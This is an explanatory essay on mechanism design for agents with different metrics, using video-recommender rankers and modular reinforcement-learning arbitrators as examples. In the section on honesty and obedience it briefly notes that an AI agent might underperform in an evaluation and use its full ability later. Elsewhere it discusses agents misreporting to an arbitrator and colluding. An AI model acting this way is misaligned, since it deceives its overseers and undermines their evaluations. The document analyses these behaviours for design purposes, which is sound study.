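# Truthful cooperation among agents that optimise different metrics

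## What does it mean for agents with different metrics to cooperate truthfully?

Many automated systems consist of parts that pursue different goals. A video platform may run one program that looks for videos people will watch for a long time and another that looks for videos people will like, while the company behind the platform wants some blend of the two. The company depends on information that only the programs have, but a program rewarded only for watch time has no incentive to report that information accurately if distorting it would increase watch time. Economists have studied the same problem among people and firms since the 1960s, in a field called mechanism design. It is the study of which rules lead to good outcomes when the participants know things that the designer of the rules does not.

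Here, an *agent* is a program, model or team that optimises one *metric*, a measured quantity such as minutes watched or number of likes, inside a larger system. The *global objective* is what the system's owner wants to maximise. Each agent has *private information*, which the rest of the system cannot observe, and sends a *report*, which may not match that information. An *arbitrator* collects the reports and picks an action. The *mechanism* is the announced rule that turns reports into a decision and, in some designs, payments. The idea of a mechanism comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), he described markets, votes and committees as systems in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every set of messages.

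The problem is still open for video platforms. In their Google survey *Multi-Agent Video Recommenders*, Ranganathan, Dharmaratnakar and colleagues (2026) expect agents that optimise watch time to conflict with those that optimise likes. They call for mechanisms under which such agents "cooperate truthfully and robustly toward the global system objective".

### Three videos and two agents

Suppose a platform must choose one of three videos to show next. Two agents value the videos on a common scale as follows, and the platform's global objective is the sum of their values.

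| Video | Watch-time agent | Like agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 10 |

B is best for the platform, although it is neither agent's favourite. Equal weights are a simplification, but B stays ahead as long as a point of likes counts for between 0.6 and 2.5 points of watch time.

The arbitrator cannot see these values. It adds up the reports it receives and shows the video with the highest total, so B wins if both agents report honestly. If the watch-time agent instead reports 10, 0, 0, the totals become 11, 6 and 8, and A wins. The watch-time agent then gets 10 instead of 7, the like agent gets 1 instead of 6, and the platform gets 11 instead of 13. The false report is accurate about A and understates B and C. A smaller distortion also works, since A still wins if the watch-time agent reports 4 instead of 7 for B and everything else is honest.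 The like agent can gain by misreporting too. If it reports 0, 0, 10 while the watch-time agent is honest, the totals are 10, 7 and 12, and C wins.

The two distortions need not cancel out. Suppose the arbitrator accepts only reports between 0 and 10 and settles ties in favour of A. If the watch-time agent reports 10, 0, 0, video A has a reported total of at least 10. The like agent can raise B or C to at most 10, so it cannot stop A from winning. The watch-time agent already has its best outcome, so neither agent gains by changing its report. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, and the total stays at 11.

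Every equilibrium of this game ends with the same video, because the watch-time agent can secure its 10 without knowing anything about the like agent. It can do this because of the tie rule. If ties went to C, the like agent could force C in the same way, and the platform's total would be 10, the worst of the three. Without a cap on reports, the game would have no equilibrium, since either agent could answer an exaggeration with a larger one. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, gives a simple version of the problem in which an auctioneer gives an item for free to whoever declares the highest value for it, and every bidder does better by declaring far more than the true figure.

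Here, an agent misreports whenever its report differs from its own estimate, whether or not it intends to deceive. A learning procedure that reinforces whatever reports led to more minutes watched could settle on reporting 10, 0, 0 by trial and error.

### Two strengths of truthfulness

A mechanism is truthful when honest reporting is each agent's best choice. The strong form of this requires honesty to be best whatever the other agents report, in which case economists call it a dominant strategy. Write *v* for an agent's true values, *v′* for any false report, *r* for the reports of the others, *f* for the rule that picks the action and *t* for the payment to the agent. The strong form then demands, for every *v*, *v′* and *r*:

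*v*(*f*(*v*, *r*)) + *t*(*v*, *r*) ≥ *v*(*f*(*v′*, *r*)) + *t*(*v′*, *r*)

The sum rule, which has no payments, fails the test at the numbers above. When the like agent is honest, the left side is 7 for the watch-time agent and the right side is 10. Whether a rule passes depends heavily on *t*. Theodore Groves and Edward Clarke found payments that satisfy the inequality, while theorems about voting exclude most rules without payments.

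The weak form requires only that honesty be best when the other agents are honest too, on average over the values they might have. The Nobel lecture *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives an example in which a seller values an object at $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at $20 or $100. Each value is equally likely, and each trader knows only their own. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends a trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, and sets the price halfway between. If the buyer is honest, a seller who values the object at $0 gets $10 or $50 by being honest, an average of $30. Falsely claiming $80 loses the sale to the $20 buyer but brings in $90 from the $100 buyer, an average of $45, so setting the price halfway does not make honesty best even in the weak sense.

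Myerson fixes this by making the false claim riskier and the honest one more rewarding. If only one trader reports being eager (a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100), the trade goes through with probability 5/6, at a price that gives the eager trader the whole gain. Two eager traders still trade at $50. The $0 seller now expects $33.33 from either the honest report or the false claim, so the seller gains nothing by lying. The drawback is a 1-in-12 chance that a worthwhile trade falls through.

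The repair works only if neither trader knows the other's report before sending their own. A seller who learned that the buyer had reported $100 would make $50 by being honest but, on average, $66.67 by claiming $80. The repaired plan is therefore truthful in the weak sense but not the strong one. This matters for software agents, because one agent's report may well be in a shared log before another sends its own.

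An owner who mostly cares about the outcome can still consider only truthful mechanisms, because any outcome that agents reach in equilibrium under some mechanism can also be reached under a truthful one. This theorem is called the revelation principle. Allan Gibbard first formulated it in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, then extended it. The proof constructs the truthful mechanism by having the arbitrator apply the distortions that agents make under the original mechanism. In the running example, the new arbitrator would accept the watch-time agent's honest report of 10, 7, 2, change it to 10, 0, 0, add the reports and pick A. The agent can't gain from a false report because the arbitrator already distorts on its behalf.

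The platform still gets A, so truthfulness alone doesn't improve its outcome. The principle is more useful for showing what is impossible. If no truthful mechanism picks the best action, no mechanism does, however elaborate its bidding rounds or negotiations. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) applies this to trade between one buyer and one seller with private values. No truthful mechanism that leaves both free to walk away completes every worthwhile trade and no others, so no form of haggling or auction does either.

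The principle guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that the same mechanism may have other, worse equilibria in which the agents could get stuck. The principle also assumes an arbitrator that follows its announced rule and does not exploit what the agents tell it. Myerson includes this assumption as a "trustworthy central mediator".

### What cooperation includes besides honest reports

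Suppose both agents report honestly and the arbitrator picks B, but the watch-time agent controls playback. It could cut B short and start A, in which case the honest reports would have achieved little. Myerson distinguishes two problems, using terms from insurance. Adverse selection is the difficulty of getting people to share information honestly, and moral hazard is the difficulty of getting them to follow the plan when nobody can monitor them.

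Honesty and obedience are hard to treat separately for AI agents. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, argue that because these agents carry out actions as well as supply information, a mechanism must secure both, and must also deter an agent from misreporting first and disobeying afterwards. For instance, an agent might perform below its ability in an evaluation and then use its full ability later. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the analysis to lasting relationships, in which an agent may learn something new between its report and its action. The designer then has to consider each possible false report together with the best action that could follow it. When the arbitrator carries out the decision itself, Tian's conditions require only honest reporting. This applies to the running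 example, where the arbitrator simply shows a video, so the example is easier than many real systems.

Cooperation can also mean that agents make no side deals. The usual definition of truthfulness does not cover these. Nisan defines manipulation as one participant gaining by changing its report while the others keep theirs fixed. A mechanism can prevent this and still let two agents gain by coordinating their reports. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists collusion as a kind of failure distinct from miscoordination and conflict.

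Side deals can also help the owner. In the equilibrium where A wins, a switch to B would make the watch-time agent lose 3 and the like agent gain 5. If the like agent could give 4 of its 5 to the watch-time agent, both would be better off with B. The platform would be too, because its objective is exactly the sum of the two agents' values. Side deals are dangerous when the owner cares about something that neither metric captures, or when the mechanism charges the agents and they can lower the charges by misreporting together.

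### Who can rewrite the rewards?

If the platform rewarded the watch-time agent for total value instead of minutes, the agent would score 11 by reporting 10, 0, 0 and 13 by reporting honestly, so it would no longer gain from the false report. Whether an owner can change an agent's reward in this way varies widely between kinds of systems.

Truthful cooperation is easiest where one owner trains all the agents. Ranganathan and colleagues describe such a system for short videos, MMRF, in which a main agent maximises watch time and draws on auxiliary agents for follows, likes and comments. *Rethinking Recommendation Paradigms* (2026) proposes giving agents different objectives, on the grounds that a single large model entangles engagement, long-term value and compliance so thoroughly that nobody can adjust the balance in a principled way. In systems like these, the owner sets every reward and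 can change it. Bergemann and colleagues point out that this costs little, because increasing a number in a training signal need not take money the way a bonus for a person does. The owner can therefore choose whether to use separate metrics, and has to decide whether they are worth the misreporting they invite.

The situation is different when separate firms build the parts. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) begins with an imaginary "omnipotent" recommender that can make any creator produce any content, then drops this assumption because real creators have their own skills, costs and interests. A platform can add incentives through money, exposure or rules, but it cannot change what a creator wants. Teams inside one company fall in between, since management can change a team's targets but may not know enough about the team's work to choose good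 ones.

When separate firms are involved, the arbitrator may also have its own interests. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) considers a software agent that shops on a user's behalf, and predicts that platforms will try to infer the user's wider situation from the goal the agent submits. An honest report to such a platform could hurt the user, and the platform is not the trustworthy mediator that the revelation principle assumes. The principle can also fail when several platforms compete for the same participant, because the participant's choice among one platform's offers depends on the others' offers.

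The owner of a language-model agent can easily rewrite the goal in its prompt but cannot be sure how the change will affect the agent's behaviour. Ranganathan and colleagues note that incentives written in natural language leave the model room to interpret them in ways the developer did not intend. Bergemann and colleagues treat a model's preferences as an opaque by-product of training that shifts with its instructions. The stated goal may also poorly represent what the owner wants. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* gives the example of an agent told to buy a reliable laptop for work, which might settle on the cheapest machine with decent reviews. Honest reporting would not correct that mismatch.

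Such agents do respond to incentives in the prompt, at least roughly. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents' stated confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they were rewarded for being selected. But a proof that honesty maximises the announced reward protects the owner only to the extent that the model pursues that reward, which should be tested when the agent is prompted.

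## How do video platforms combine watch time and likes today?

Large video platforms usually rank videos in two stages. Models first predict how a viewer will respond to each candidate video, such as how long they will watch and how likely they are to like it. A second step merges these predictions into one score, and the videos with the highest scores appear first. In *Uncertainty as Remedy*, Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this the dominant design in the industry. They work at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users, whose researchers have published much of the evidence on how watch time and likes interact.

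The simplest way to merge predictions is a weighted sum. Gu, Tavares and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming*, give the version that the live-streaming service Twitch uses in 2026:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₅*p*₅

Each *p* is the predicted probability that the viewer takes a certain action, and each *w* is the weight Twitch gives that action. The five actions are playing a channel briefly, playing it for longer, chatting, following and spending money. According to *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Kuaishou's engineers instead used to put each prediction through a simple function, multiply the results and tune the parameters by hand.

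In the running example, A wins if watch time counts double (the totals for A, B and C are 21, 20 and 12), and C wins if likes count triple (13, 25 and 26). Multiplying the original values gives 10, 42 and 16. B wins more clearly this way than when the values are added, because a low value on either metric greatly reduces the product.

Companies cannot measure how many minutes of watch time a like is worth. Engineers first chose the weights for watch time and likes by hand, as Shao and colleagues recount, and later used automated searches. Twitch picks candidate weights in offline tests, then chooses the final values in live experiments based on business results. Creators may also change what they make in response to the weights, which makes good weights harder to find.

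### A watch-time policy that stays close to the others

When a system learns directly from a weighted sum, watch time dominates the training signal, because every view produces some watch time but a viewer may go through dozens of videos without liking or sharing one. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, dealt with this at Kuaishou by having the ranker maximise watch time over a whole session while keeping likes, shares and other responses above set minimums. In the running example, a minimum of 5 for likes rules out A, and B then has the most watch time. A minimum of 7 leaves only C.

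The method approximates these minimums through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Each signal has a *policy*, which picks videos, and a *critic*, which predicts the total future reward. In the first stage, the policy for each auxiliary signal learns to raise only that signal, such as likes or comments. In the second stage, a watch-time policy learns to raise watch time while staying close to the first-stage policies.

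If likes are the only auxiliary signal, the ideal second-stage policy picks each video with a probability proportional to

*L* · exp(*W*/λ)

where *L* is the probability that the like policy picks the video, *W* is its value for watch time, and λ sets how closely the new policy must follow the like policy. Suppose the like policy picks A, B and C with probabilities of 5%, 35% and 60%, and *W* is 10, 7 and 2. With λ = 1, the new policy picks A 74% of the time. With λ = 3, it picks B 58% of the time, and with λ = 10 its most frequent choice is C, at 47%. So λ does much the same job as the weights in the sum, and somebody still has to choose it. Cai and colleagues used one value for all the auxiliary signals because that was more practical in production.

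For the live test, Cai and colleagues pooled shares, downloads and comments into a single auxiliary reward. Compared with Kuaishou's existing ranker, their full method raised watch time by 0.379%, shares by 3.376% and downloads by 1.733%, but lowered comments by 0.619%. They treat a 0.1% change in watch time as statistically significant on a platform of this size. The first-stage policy alone raised watch time by 0.117%, although its reward did not include watch time. They suggest that videos which prompt people to interact are also more interesting to watch.

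### One agent per metric

A year later, *A Model-based Multi-Agent Personalized Short-Video Recommender System* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2024) argued against treating watch time and interactions as competing goals, because people who comment on a video tend to spend longer on it. In the paper's system, MMRF, the watch-time agent and the auxiliary agents learn from each other.

Before scoring all the candidate videos, each agent receives information from the other agents through *attention*, a technique that compares the agents' internal representations and gives more weight to the more relevant ones. The auxiliary agents score first. The watch-time agent then decides using both their scores and the information from attention.

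Training ties the agents together more tightly. Write θ for the adjustable parameters of the like agent, *Q*ₗ for its critic's estimate of future likes and *Q*ᵥ for the watch-time critic's estimate of future watch time. Each round of training changes θ in two ways:

θ ← θ + β · (direction that raises *Q*ₗ) + α · (direction that raises *Q*ᵥ)

So the like agent learns partly to find videos people will like and partly to produce scores that help the watch-time agent. In the running example, its scores may change from 1, 6 and 8 if other numbers would lead to more watch time.

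MMRF also trains on videos that the platform considered but didn't show. The platform's ranker scores about 400 candidates per request but shows only 6, so the platform has no data on how viewers would have responded to the rest. Zhou and colleagues built a model that simulates those missing responses and added a sample of them to the training data.

The live test compared MMRF and the two-stage method with a conventional ranker. The models trained for a month and were then frozen, and the results were measured over one day.

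| Change from the conventional ranker | Two-stage method | MMRF |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.32% | +0.55% |
| Videos viewed | +0.31% | +0.54% |
| Follows | +0.69% | +1.45% |
| Comments | +0.42% | +1.28% |

MMRF did best on every measure, but the test lasted only one day and the table has no figure for likes. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of having several agents, because MMRF had the simulated responses too.

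Zhou and colleagues did measure likes in an offline test, which used KuaiRand, a public set of viewing logs, to estimate how each method would have performed. The result was less favourable to MMRF, which beat the two-stage method on watch time, 11.54 against 11.04, but earned about 11% fewer likes, 1.170 per hundred videos against 1.320.

### How far do watch time and likes conflict?

A trade-off of likes for watch time only partly explains MMRF's result on KuaiRand. A version of MMRF without the simulated responses scored 11.45 on watch time and 1.308 on likes, nearly matching the two-stage method on likes while keeping most of the lead in watch time. The watch-time critic trained the like agent in that version too, so shared training does not by itself explain the lost likes.

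Results for comments were also mixed. Comments fell under all the reinforcement-learning methods that Cai and colleagues tested live, and the researchers attributed this to a natural trade-off with watch time. Yet the same two-stage method raised comments by 0.42% in the later test by Zhou and colleagues. Whether two metrics appear to conflict can depend on the ranker used for comparison and on how engineers set up the new one.

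Tests of Kuaishou's next ranker, EMER, gave clearer evidence that watch time and likes conflict. In 2025, EMER replaced the hand-tuned formula with a single network that compares all the candidates for a request. During training, a metric gets extra weight if the newest version of the network scores worse on it than the previous version did. For example, a metric whose score drops by a tenth gets a weight of about 1.11. He, Xu and colleagues tested the full system and five reduced versions, each missing one component. In the feed where the full system raised both watch time and likes, all five reduced versions raised watch time by between 1.0% and 1.7% but lowered likes by between 0.5% and 1.7%. The version with fixed weights raised watch time the most, by 1.689%, but lowered comments by 7.4% and shares by 8.1%.

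Part of the conflict comes from the limited time in a session. He, Xu and colleagues give the example of a viewer with 20 seconds to spend and three available videos. The first lasts 20 seconds and has a 0.8 chance of an interaction such as a like, the second lasts 10 seconds and has a 0.7 chance, and the third lasts 5 seconds and has a 0.4 chance. Ranking by chance of interaction puts the first video on top, which fills the session and yields 0.8 expected interactions. Showing the two shorter videos instead takes 15 seconds and yields 1.1. EMER therefore divides each predicted chance of interaction by the predicted watch time. Without this correction, likes fell by 1.649% and follows by 7.948%. The full system raised both slightly and also increased watch time more than the uncorrected version did.

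Training one model to predict several metrics can also make some of its predictions worse. When Gu and colleagues trained one model to predict all five Twitch actions, it ranked long plays 4.2% to 4.6% worse than a model trained only on short plays. They attribute the drop to short plays, which are far more common than follows or purchases and dominate the updates to the shared model. Every long play begins as a short one, so the drop probably has more to do with how the model learns than with what viewers want. Twitch now uses a separate model for short plays and predicts the other four actions together.

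### What the newest rankers achieve

Twitch moved to this design through three live experiments of 14 days each. The old ranker mainly predicted short plays. Adding separate models for chats, follows and spending raised daily active viewers by 0.09%, long plays by 0.16% and revenue per regular viewer by 0.56%.

The second experiment gave regular viewers different weights from new and occasional ones. Regulars supply about four times as much training data, so a single set of weights would suit them best. Twitch now puts most of the weight on short plays for new and occasional viewers, and balances long plays, chats, follows and spending for regulars. The change raised daily activity among new and occasional viewers by 0.15% and their long plays by 0.25%, with no significant change among regulars. In the third experiment, Gu and colleagues moved long plays, chats, follows and spending into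 one shared model, which raised follows by 0.27%. Twitch still uses a weighted sum, but with better predictions and more than one set of weights.

Kuaishou has continued to develop the single network. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) added a third kind of evidence by asking viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears on only about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those who see it click on it, so a separate part of the network handles the answers to keep the behavioural data from overwhelming them. Shao and colleagues instead give more training weight to videos on which the predictions disagree, measured by how much a video's rank varies from one metric to another. In the running example, A ranks first for watch time and last for likes, C is the reverse, and B ranks second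 on both, so A and C would get the extra weight. *UniFormer* (2026) presents a more efficient architecture for large ranking models and tests it on Kuaishou.

These live tests give the following changes relative to whichever ranker each system replaced or extended.

| Test | Watch time | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| He, Xu and colleagues, first feed | +1.542% | +0.435% |
| He, Xu and colleagues, second feed | +2.283% | −0.270% |
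| Li and colleagues, first feed | +0.563% | +0.497% |
| Li and colleagues, second feed | +0.456% | +0.243% |
| *UniFormer*, main app | +0.729% | +0.155% |
| *UniFormer*, Lite app | +1.113% | +1.089% |
| Shao and colleagues, added to EMER | +0.030% | +0.939% |
| Shao and colleagues, added to the questionnaire system | +0.221% | +1.349% |

Both metrics rose in seven of the eight tests, but they may still conflict. Companies mostly publish the systems that worked, and a ranker with room for improvement can get better on both metrics at once. Suppose a platform has been showing a fourth video, D, worth 5 for watch time and 4 for likes. Switching to B raises both numbers. After that, switching to A would reduce likes, and switching to C would reduce watch time. The joint gains suggest that the older rankers were still showing many videos like D.

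Better information about the behaviour behind a metric can also improve several metrics at once. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a ranker that predicts when a viewer will like a video during playback. It gives more credit to late likes, which come from people who have kept watching, and less to early, indiscriminate ones. This raised watch time by 0.13% and the interaction rate by 3.5%. Rare behaviours seem to have the most room to improve. When *DrEM* (2026) added a method for handling noisy predictions to EMER, follows rose by 1.197% and comments by 1.388%, but video views by only 0.691%.

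### Modules that belong to different teams

The systems above each rank a feed for one company. In *Learning to Collaborate* (2018), Feng, Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba studied conflicts between two search engines on its shopping site Taobao, one for the whole site and one for searches inside a single shop. A better ranker for the main search raised sales through that search by 5.02% but lowered sales through in-shop search by 1.17%. Improving both engines separately raised total sales by 3.72%.

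Feng and colleagues then trained the engines as two agents with one shared critic, which estimated the future reward from both. The agents also exchanged a running summary of what shoppers had seen and done. Total sales rose by 4.54%, and in-shop sales by 2.57% instead of 0.87%. The main search had learned to give more weight to the popularity of a product's shop, which sent more people into shops where the other engine could generate sales. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the shared goal, since the agents also had more information about each shopper than the separate engines did.

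Sharing information is harder when several modules must fill the same page at once. *Learning to Collaborate in Multi-Module Recommendation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning without Communication* (He, An and colleagues, 2020) describes Taobao pages on which different teams ran modules such as daily deals and top products. The modules competed, and the same phone could appear in several of them. The modules could not exchange messages while ranking, so the paper adds a *signal network*, which uses the user's data to send each module a separate signal.

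The idea comes from *correlated equilibrium*, a concept in game theory in which everyone does best by following a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. Each module is still trained to raise its own reward, while the signal network is trained to raise the average across modules. In a test on logged data, overall precision, a measure of how many clicked items reach the top of the lists, rose from 0.422 without the network to 0.495 with it. Training the network to try more varied signals raised precision to 0.615. He, An and colleagues also tested the system in a simulator but not on live users, and they did not check whether a module could do better by ignoring its signal.

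### Why these agents have no reason to lie

One owner controls the training of all these agents and already has the data they learn from. In a standard two-stage ranker, training rewards the model that predicts watch time for matching the logged watch times, whichever video wins. Predicting 0 for B when the true value is 7 would only make the model less accurate.

MMRF is closer to the running example, because each of its agents tries to raise its own metric. But the like agent's critic evaluates the agent's ranking as if the platform showed it directly, so the agent would gain nothing by exaggerating to influence the watch-time agent. The rest of the like agent's training pushes its scores toward whatever raises watch time. The watch-time agent can also use the like agent's internal representation, so the like agent has no private information.

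Taobao's two search engines share a reward, so neither benefits from misleading the other. The page modules have separate rewards, but the signal network bases its signals on the user's data rather than on reports from the modules, so they have nothing to falsify.

The agents cooperate because one owner trains them on shared gradients, the calculated directions in which to adjust their parameters. The live gains are good evidence that this works, but not that the agents are truthful, because no agent has information that the owner cannot find out and that it would gain by misreporting. A team that built its own watch-time model, kept its data private and earned a bonus for minutes watched could gain by understating B, like the watch-time agent in the running example.

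## How do misleading values arise when agents report to an arbitrator?

An agent with no reason to lie can still mislead an arbitrator. Many examples come from *modular reinforcement learning*, in which engineers split one learner into several agents with separate rewards, and an arbitrator combines what they have learned into a single action. The split makes learning easier because each agent has fewer situations to learn about. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes a simulated bunny that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. A single learner has to deal with 15,625 combinations of positions for the bunny, the food and the wolf. If one agent looks for food and another avoids the wolf, each has to track only the bunny and one other position, which leaves 625 combinations.

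Agents in these systems usually report *Q-values*, which are their estimates of the total future reward that follows from taking an action in a given state. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a simple arbitrator that adds up the agents' Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. Q-values give the arbitrator more information than a recommendation from each agent would. In the running example, the agents would recommend A and C, and only their full lists of values show that B is best.

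### The illusion of control

Whether the highest sum is the right choice depends on how the agents learn. A Q-value covers the immediate reward and everything that follows, so an agent needs some assumption about what the arbitrator will do next. Write *r* for the agent's immediate reward, *s′* for the next state and γ for the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Under a learning method called Sarsa, the agent moves its estimate toward

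*r* + γ · *Q*(*s′*, the action the arbitrator actually takes next)

Under Q-learning, a more widely used method, it moves its estimate toward

*r* + γ · (the highest *Q*(*s′*, *a*) over all actions *a*)

Q-learning assumes that the learner will be able to take its best action when the time comes. This suits a learner that controls its own actions, but an agent that shares control often can't take the action it prefers. Russell and Zimdars called the resulting error in its values the *illusion of control*.

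Adding up the Sarsa targets gives the total reward plus γ times the summed Q-values of a single next action. A single learner trained on the total reward would compute the same thing, which is why Russell and Zimdars could show that their arbitrator reaches the best policy for the whole system when its agents use Sarsa. With Q-learning, each agent fills in a different next action, and the arbitrator ends up with a sum of maxima where it needs the maximum of the sums:

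max *Q*₁(*s′*, *a*) + max *Q*₂(*s′*, *a*) ≥ max [*Q*₁(*s′*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s′*, *a*)]

In the running example, the left side is 10 + 8 = 18 and the right side is 13. The left side counts A for the watch-time agent and C for the like agent, but the platform can show only one of them.

Suppose the platform can start with video E, which is worth 8 for watch time and 7 for likes, after which the session ends. Or it can start with a trailer that is worth nothing in itself and then choose among A, B and C. Let γ be 1. Agents that use Q-learning value the trailer at 10 and 8, so the arbitrator's totals are 18 for the trailer and 15 for E. It shows the trailer, then adds up the reports for A, B and C and shows B. The platform gets 13 instead of the 15 it would have got from E. Agents that use Sarsa learn that B follows the trailer and report 7 and 6 for the trailer, so the arbitrator correctly picks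 E.

More experience doesn't correct the Q-learning agents' values. Even if B follows the trailer a thousand times, the watch-time agent's update still uses the 10 it would have received from A.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, produced misleading values in a simulation with two agents that stand for moral theories. A runaway trolley will hit several people unless the system pushes a large man onto the tracks, and to reach him it must first lie to a guard. The utilitarian agent counts only the people harmed. The other agent objects to lying and objects much more to pushing. Lying and then not pushing serves neither agent, yet the system often did exactly that when the agents used Q-learning. The utilitarian agent valued the lie as if a push would follow, but the other agent then outvoted it on the push. With a Sarsa-style update this rarely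 happened, and Ecoffet and Lehman attributed the remaining cases to unstable training.

### Three assumptions about the arbitrator

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) compares three assumptions that an agent can make about future actions. An *egocentric* agent assumes the arbitrator will choose the agent's preferred actions, as in Q-learning. An *agnostic* agent assumes the arbitrator will act at random. An *empathic* agent tries to predict what the arbitrator will do. These assumptions give different values for the trailer, whose true value is 13.

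| Assumption | Watch-time agent | Like agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Agnostic | 6.33 | 5 | 11.33 |
| Empathic | 7 | 6 | 13 |

Egocentric values can stop a system from doing anything useful. Suppose the platform can also show a loading screen and decide again a moment later, with γ at 0.9. The watch-time agent values waiting at 9 (0.9 times the 10 it expects from A) and the like agent values it at 7.2. The total of 16.2 is higher than the 13 for B, so the platform waits. It then faces the same choice and waits again, forever. This happens whenever γ is above 13/18, or about 0.72. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an *attractor*. They point out that the system is not undecided between equally good options, and that adding randomness to its choices wouldn't help.

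In one navigation example, a player has fruit in three directions and a wall in the fourth. A step toward one fruit is a step away from the other two, so for any discount factor γ between 0.5 and 1, the player walks into the wall indefinitely. A low γ prevents such attractors. In a deterministic task with four possible moves, where every move can be undone and no reward is negative, no state is an attractor if γ is at most 1/3. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) links attractors to the illusion of control and notes that learning from the arbitrator's own policy avoids both. Methods that split Q-values by metric may also have trouble with high discount factors for other reasons. *FAST-Q* (2025), which has a single learner predict several reward metrics separately, failed to train with discount factors above 0.7.

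Agnostic agents can't create attractors, because they all average over the same future actions and the sum stays consistent. But they make the system too cautious. Laroche and colleagues give the example of a bridge, which looks dangerous to an agent that expects random steps. On the platform, an agnostic pair would wrongly reject the trailer for a video worth 12.

Empathic agents lead to the best overall policy if each agent sees the full state, but that condition removes much of the benefit of splitting the learner. An agent that sees only the food can't tell when the arbitrator will run from the wolf, so it has to guess, and the best policy is no longer guaranteed.

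Laroche and colleagues tested all three in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze with 76 positions, gains 1 for each fruit and loses 10 for touching one of two randomly moving ghosts. Each possible fruit position has its own agent. With γ at 0.9, the egocentric system went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It barely beat a simple single learner. The agnostic system rarely collected all the fruit because it stayed too far from the ghosts. The empathic system played nearly as well as possible, even though its agents saw only part of the state.

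An egocentric system with γ at 0.4 also did, and it finished about 20 turns faster. But at that setting, a fruit five moves away is worth only about 0.01 now, compared with 0.59 when γ is 0.9, so small errors in the rewards can hide it. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the empathic system did better than the egocentric one even when the empathic system's noise had 100 times the variance.

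Egocentric learning remains popular partly because it is practical. In a separate test on a small grid, Laroche and colleagues found that a neural network could learn egocentric values from 1,000 examples more easily than the true optimal values, although the exact optimal values lead to much better play. Q-learning can also reuse experience gathered under a different policy, which Sarsa can't easily do.

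### When one agent's rewards are ten times larger

Sarsa makes the sum correct only if the agents measure reward on the same scale. Suppose the team behind the watch-time agent switches to a unit one-tenth the size. The agent now honestly reports 100, 70 and 20, the totals become 101, 76 and 28, and A wins. If the like agent's team makes the same change instead, the totals are 20, 67 and 82, and C wins. Neither agent has changed its preferences or made a false prediction, but the one with the larger numbers effectively controls the platform.

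Simpkins and Isbell tested this with the bunny. The food agent received 1 for eating and lost 0.1 on each step without eating. The wolf agent lost 1 for meeting the wolf and received 0.1 for each step without meeting it. They then multiplied the wolf agent's rewards by 10, as if another programmer had written it. They scored the bunny separately, with 1 for eating, 0.5 for a safe step without food and 0 for meeting the wolf. The bunny settled at a clearly lower score after the change when the arbitrator added up Sarsa values. The score probably understates the problem, since a bunny that never ate but always avoided the wolf would still earn 0.5 per step.

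The same thing happens inside a single model trained on several rewards. *Multi-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, notes that when developers add rewards with mismatched scales, the rewards with larger magnitudes or variances dominate the training signal.

### Arbitrators that learn from their own reward

One fix is to give the arbitrator its own reward, so that it doesn't have to rely on the size of the values the agents report. In Simpkins and Isbell's method, Arbi-Q, the arbitrator learns which agent to obey in each state, and the system takes that agent's preferred action. In their experiment, the arbitrator's reward was the bunny's score. The arbitrator learned to obey the wolf agent when the wolf was close and the food agent otherwise, and multiplying the wolf agent's rewards by 10 did not change the result.

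The drawback is that Arbi-Q can't choose a compromise that is no agent's favourite. In the running example, it can follow the watch-time agent and get 11 from A, or follow the like agent and get 10 from C, but it can't get 13 from B. A like agent that anticipated the arbitrator's choice would do better to name B than its real favourite, C. The arbitrator would then choose B over A, and the like agent would get 6 instead of 1. In this case, a strategic report would also help the platform. Arbi-Q's agents don't learn to report strategically, because each learns only which action best serves its own reward. Other designs, including W-learning and the method in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (2026), let agents bid for control.

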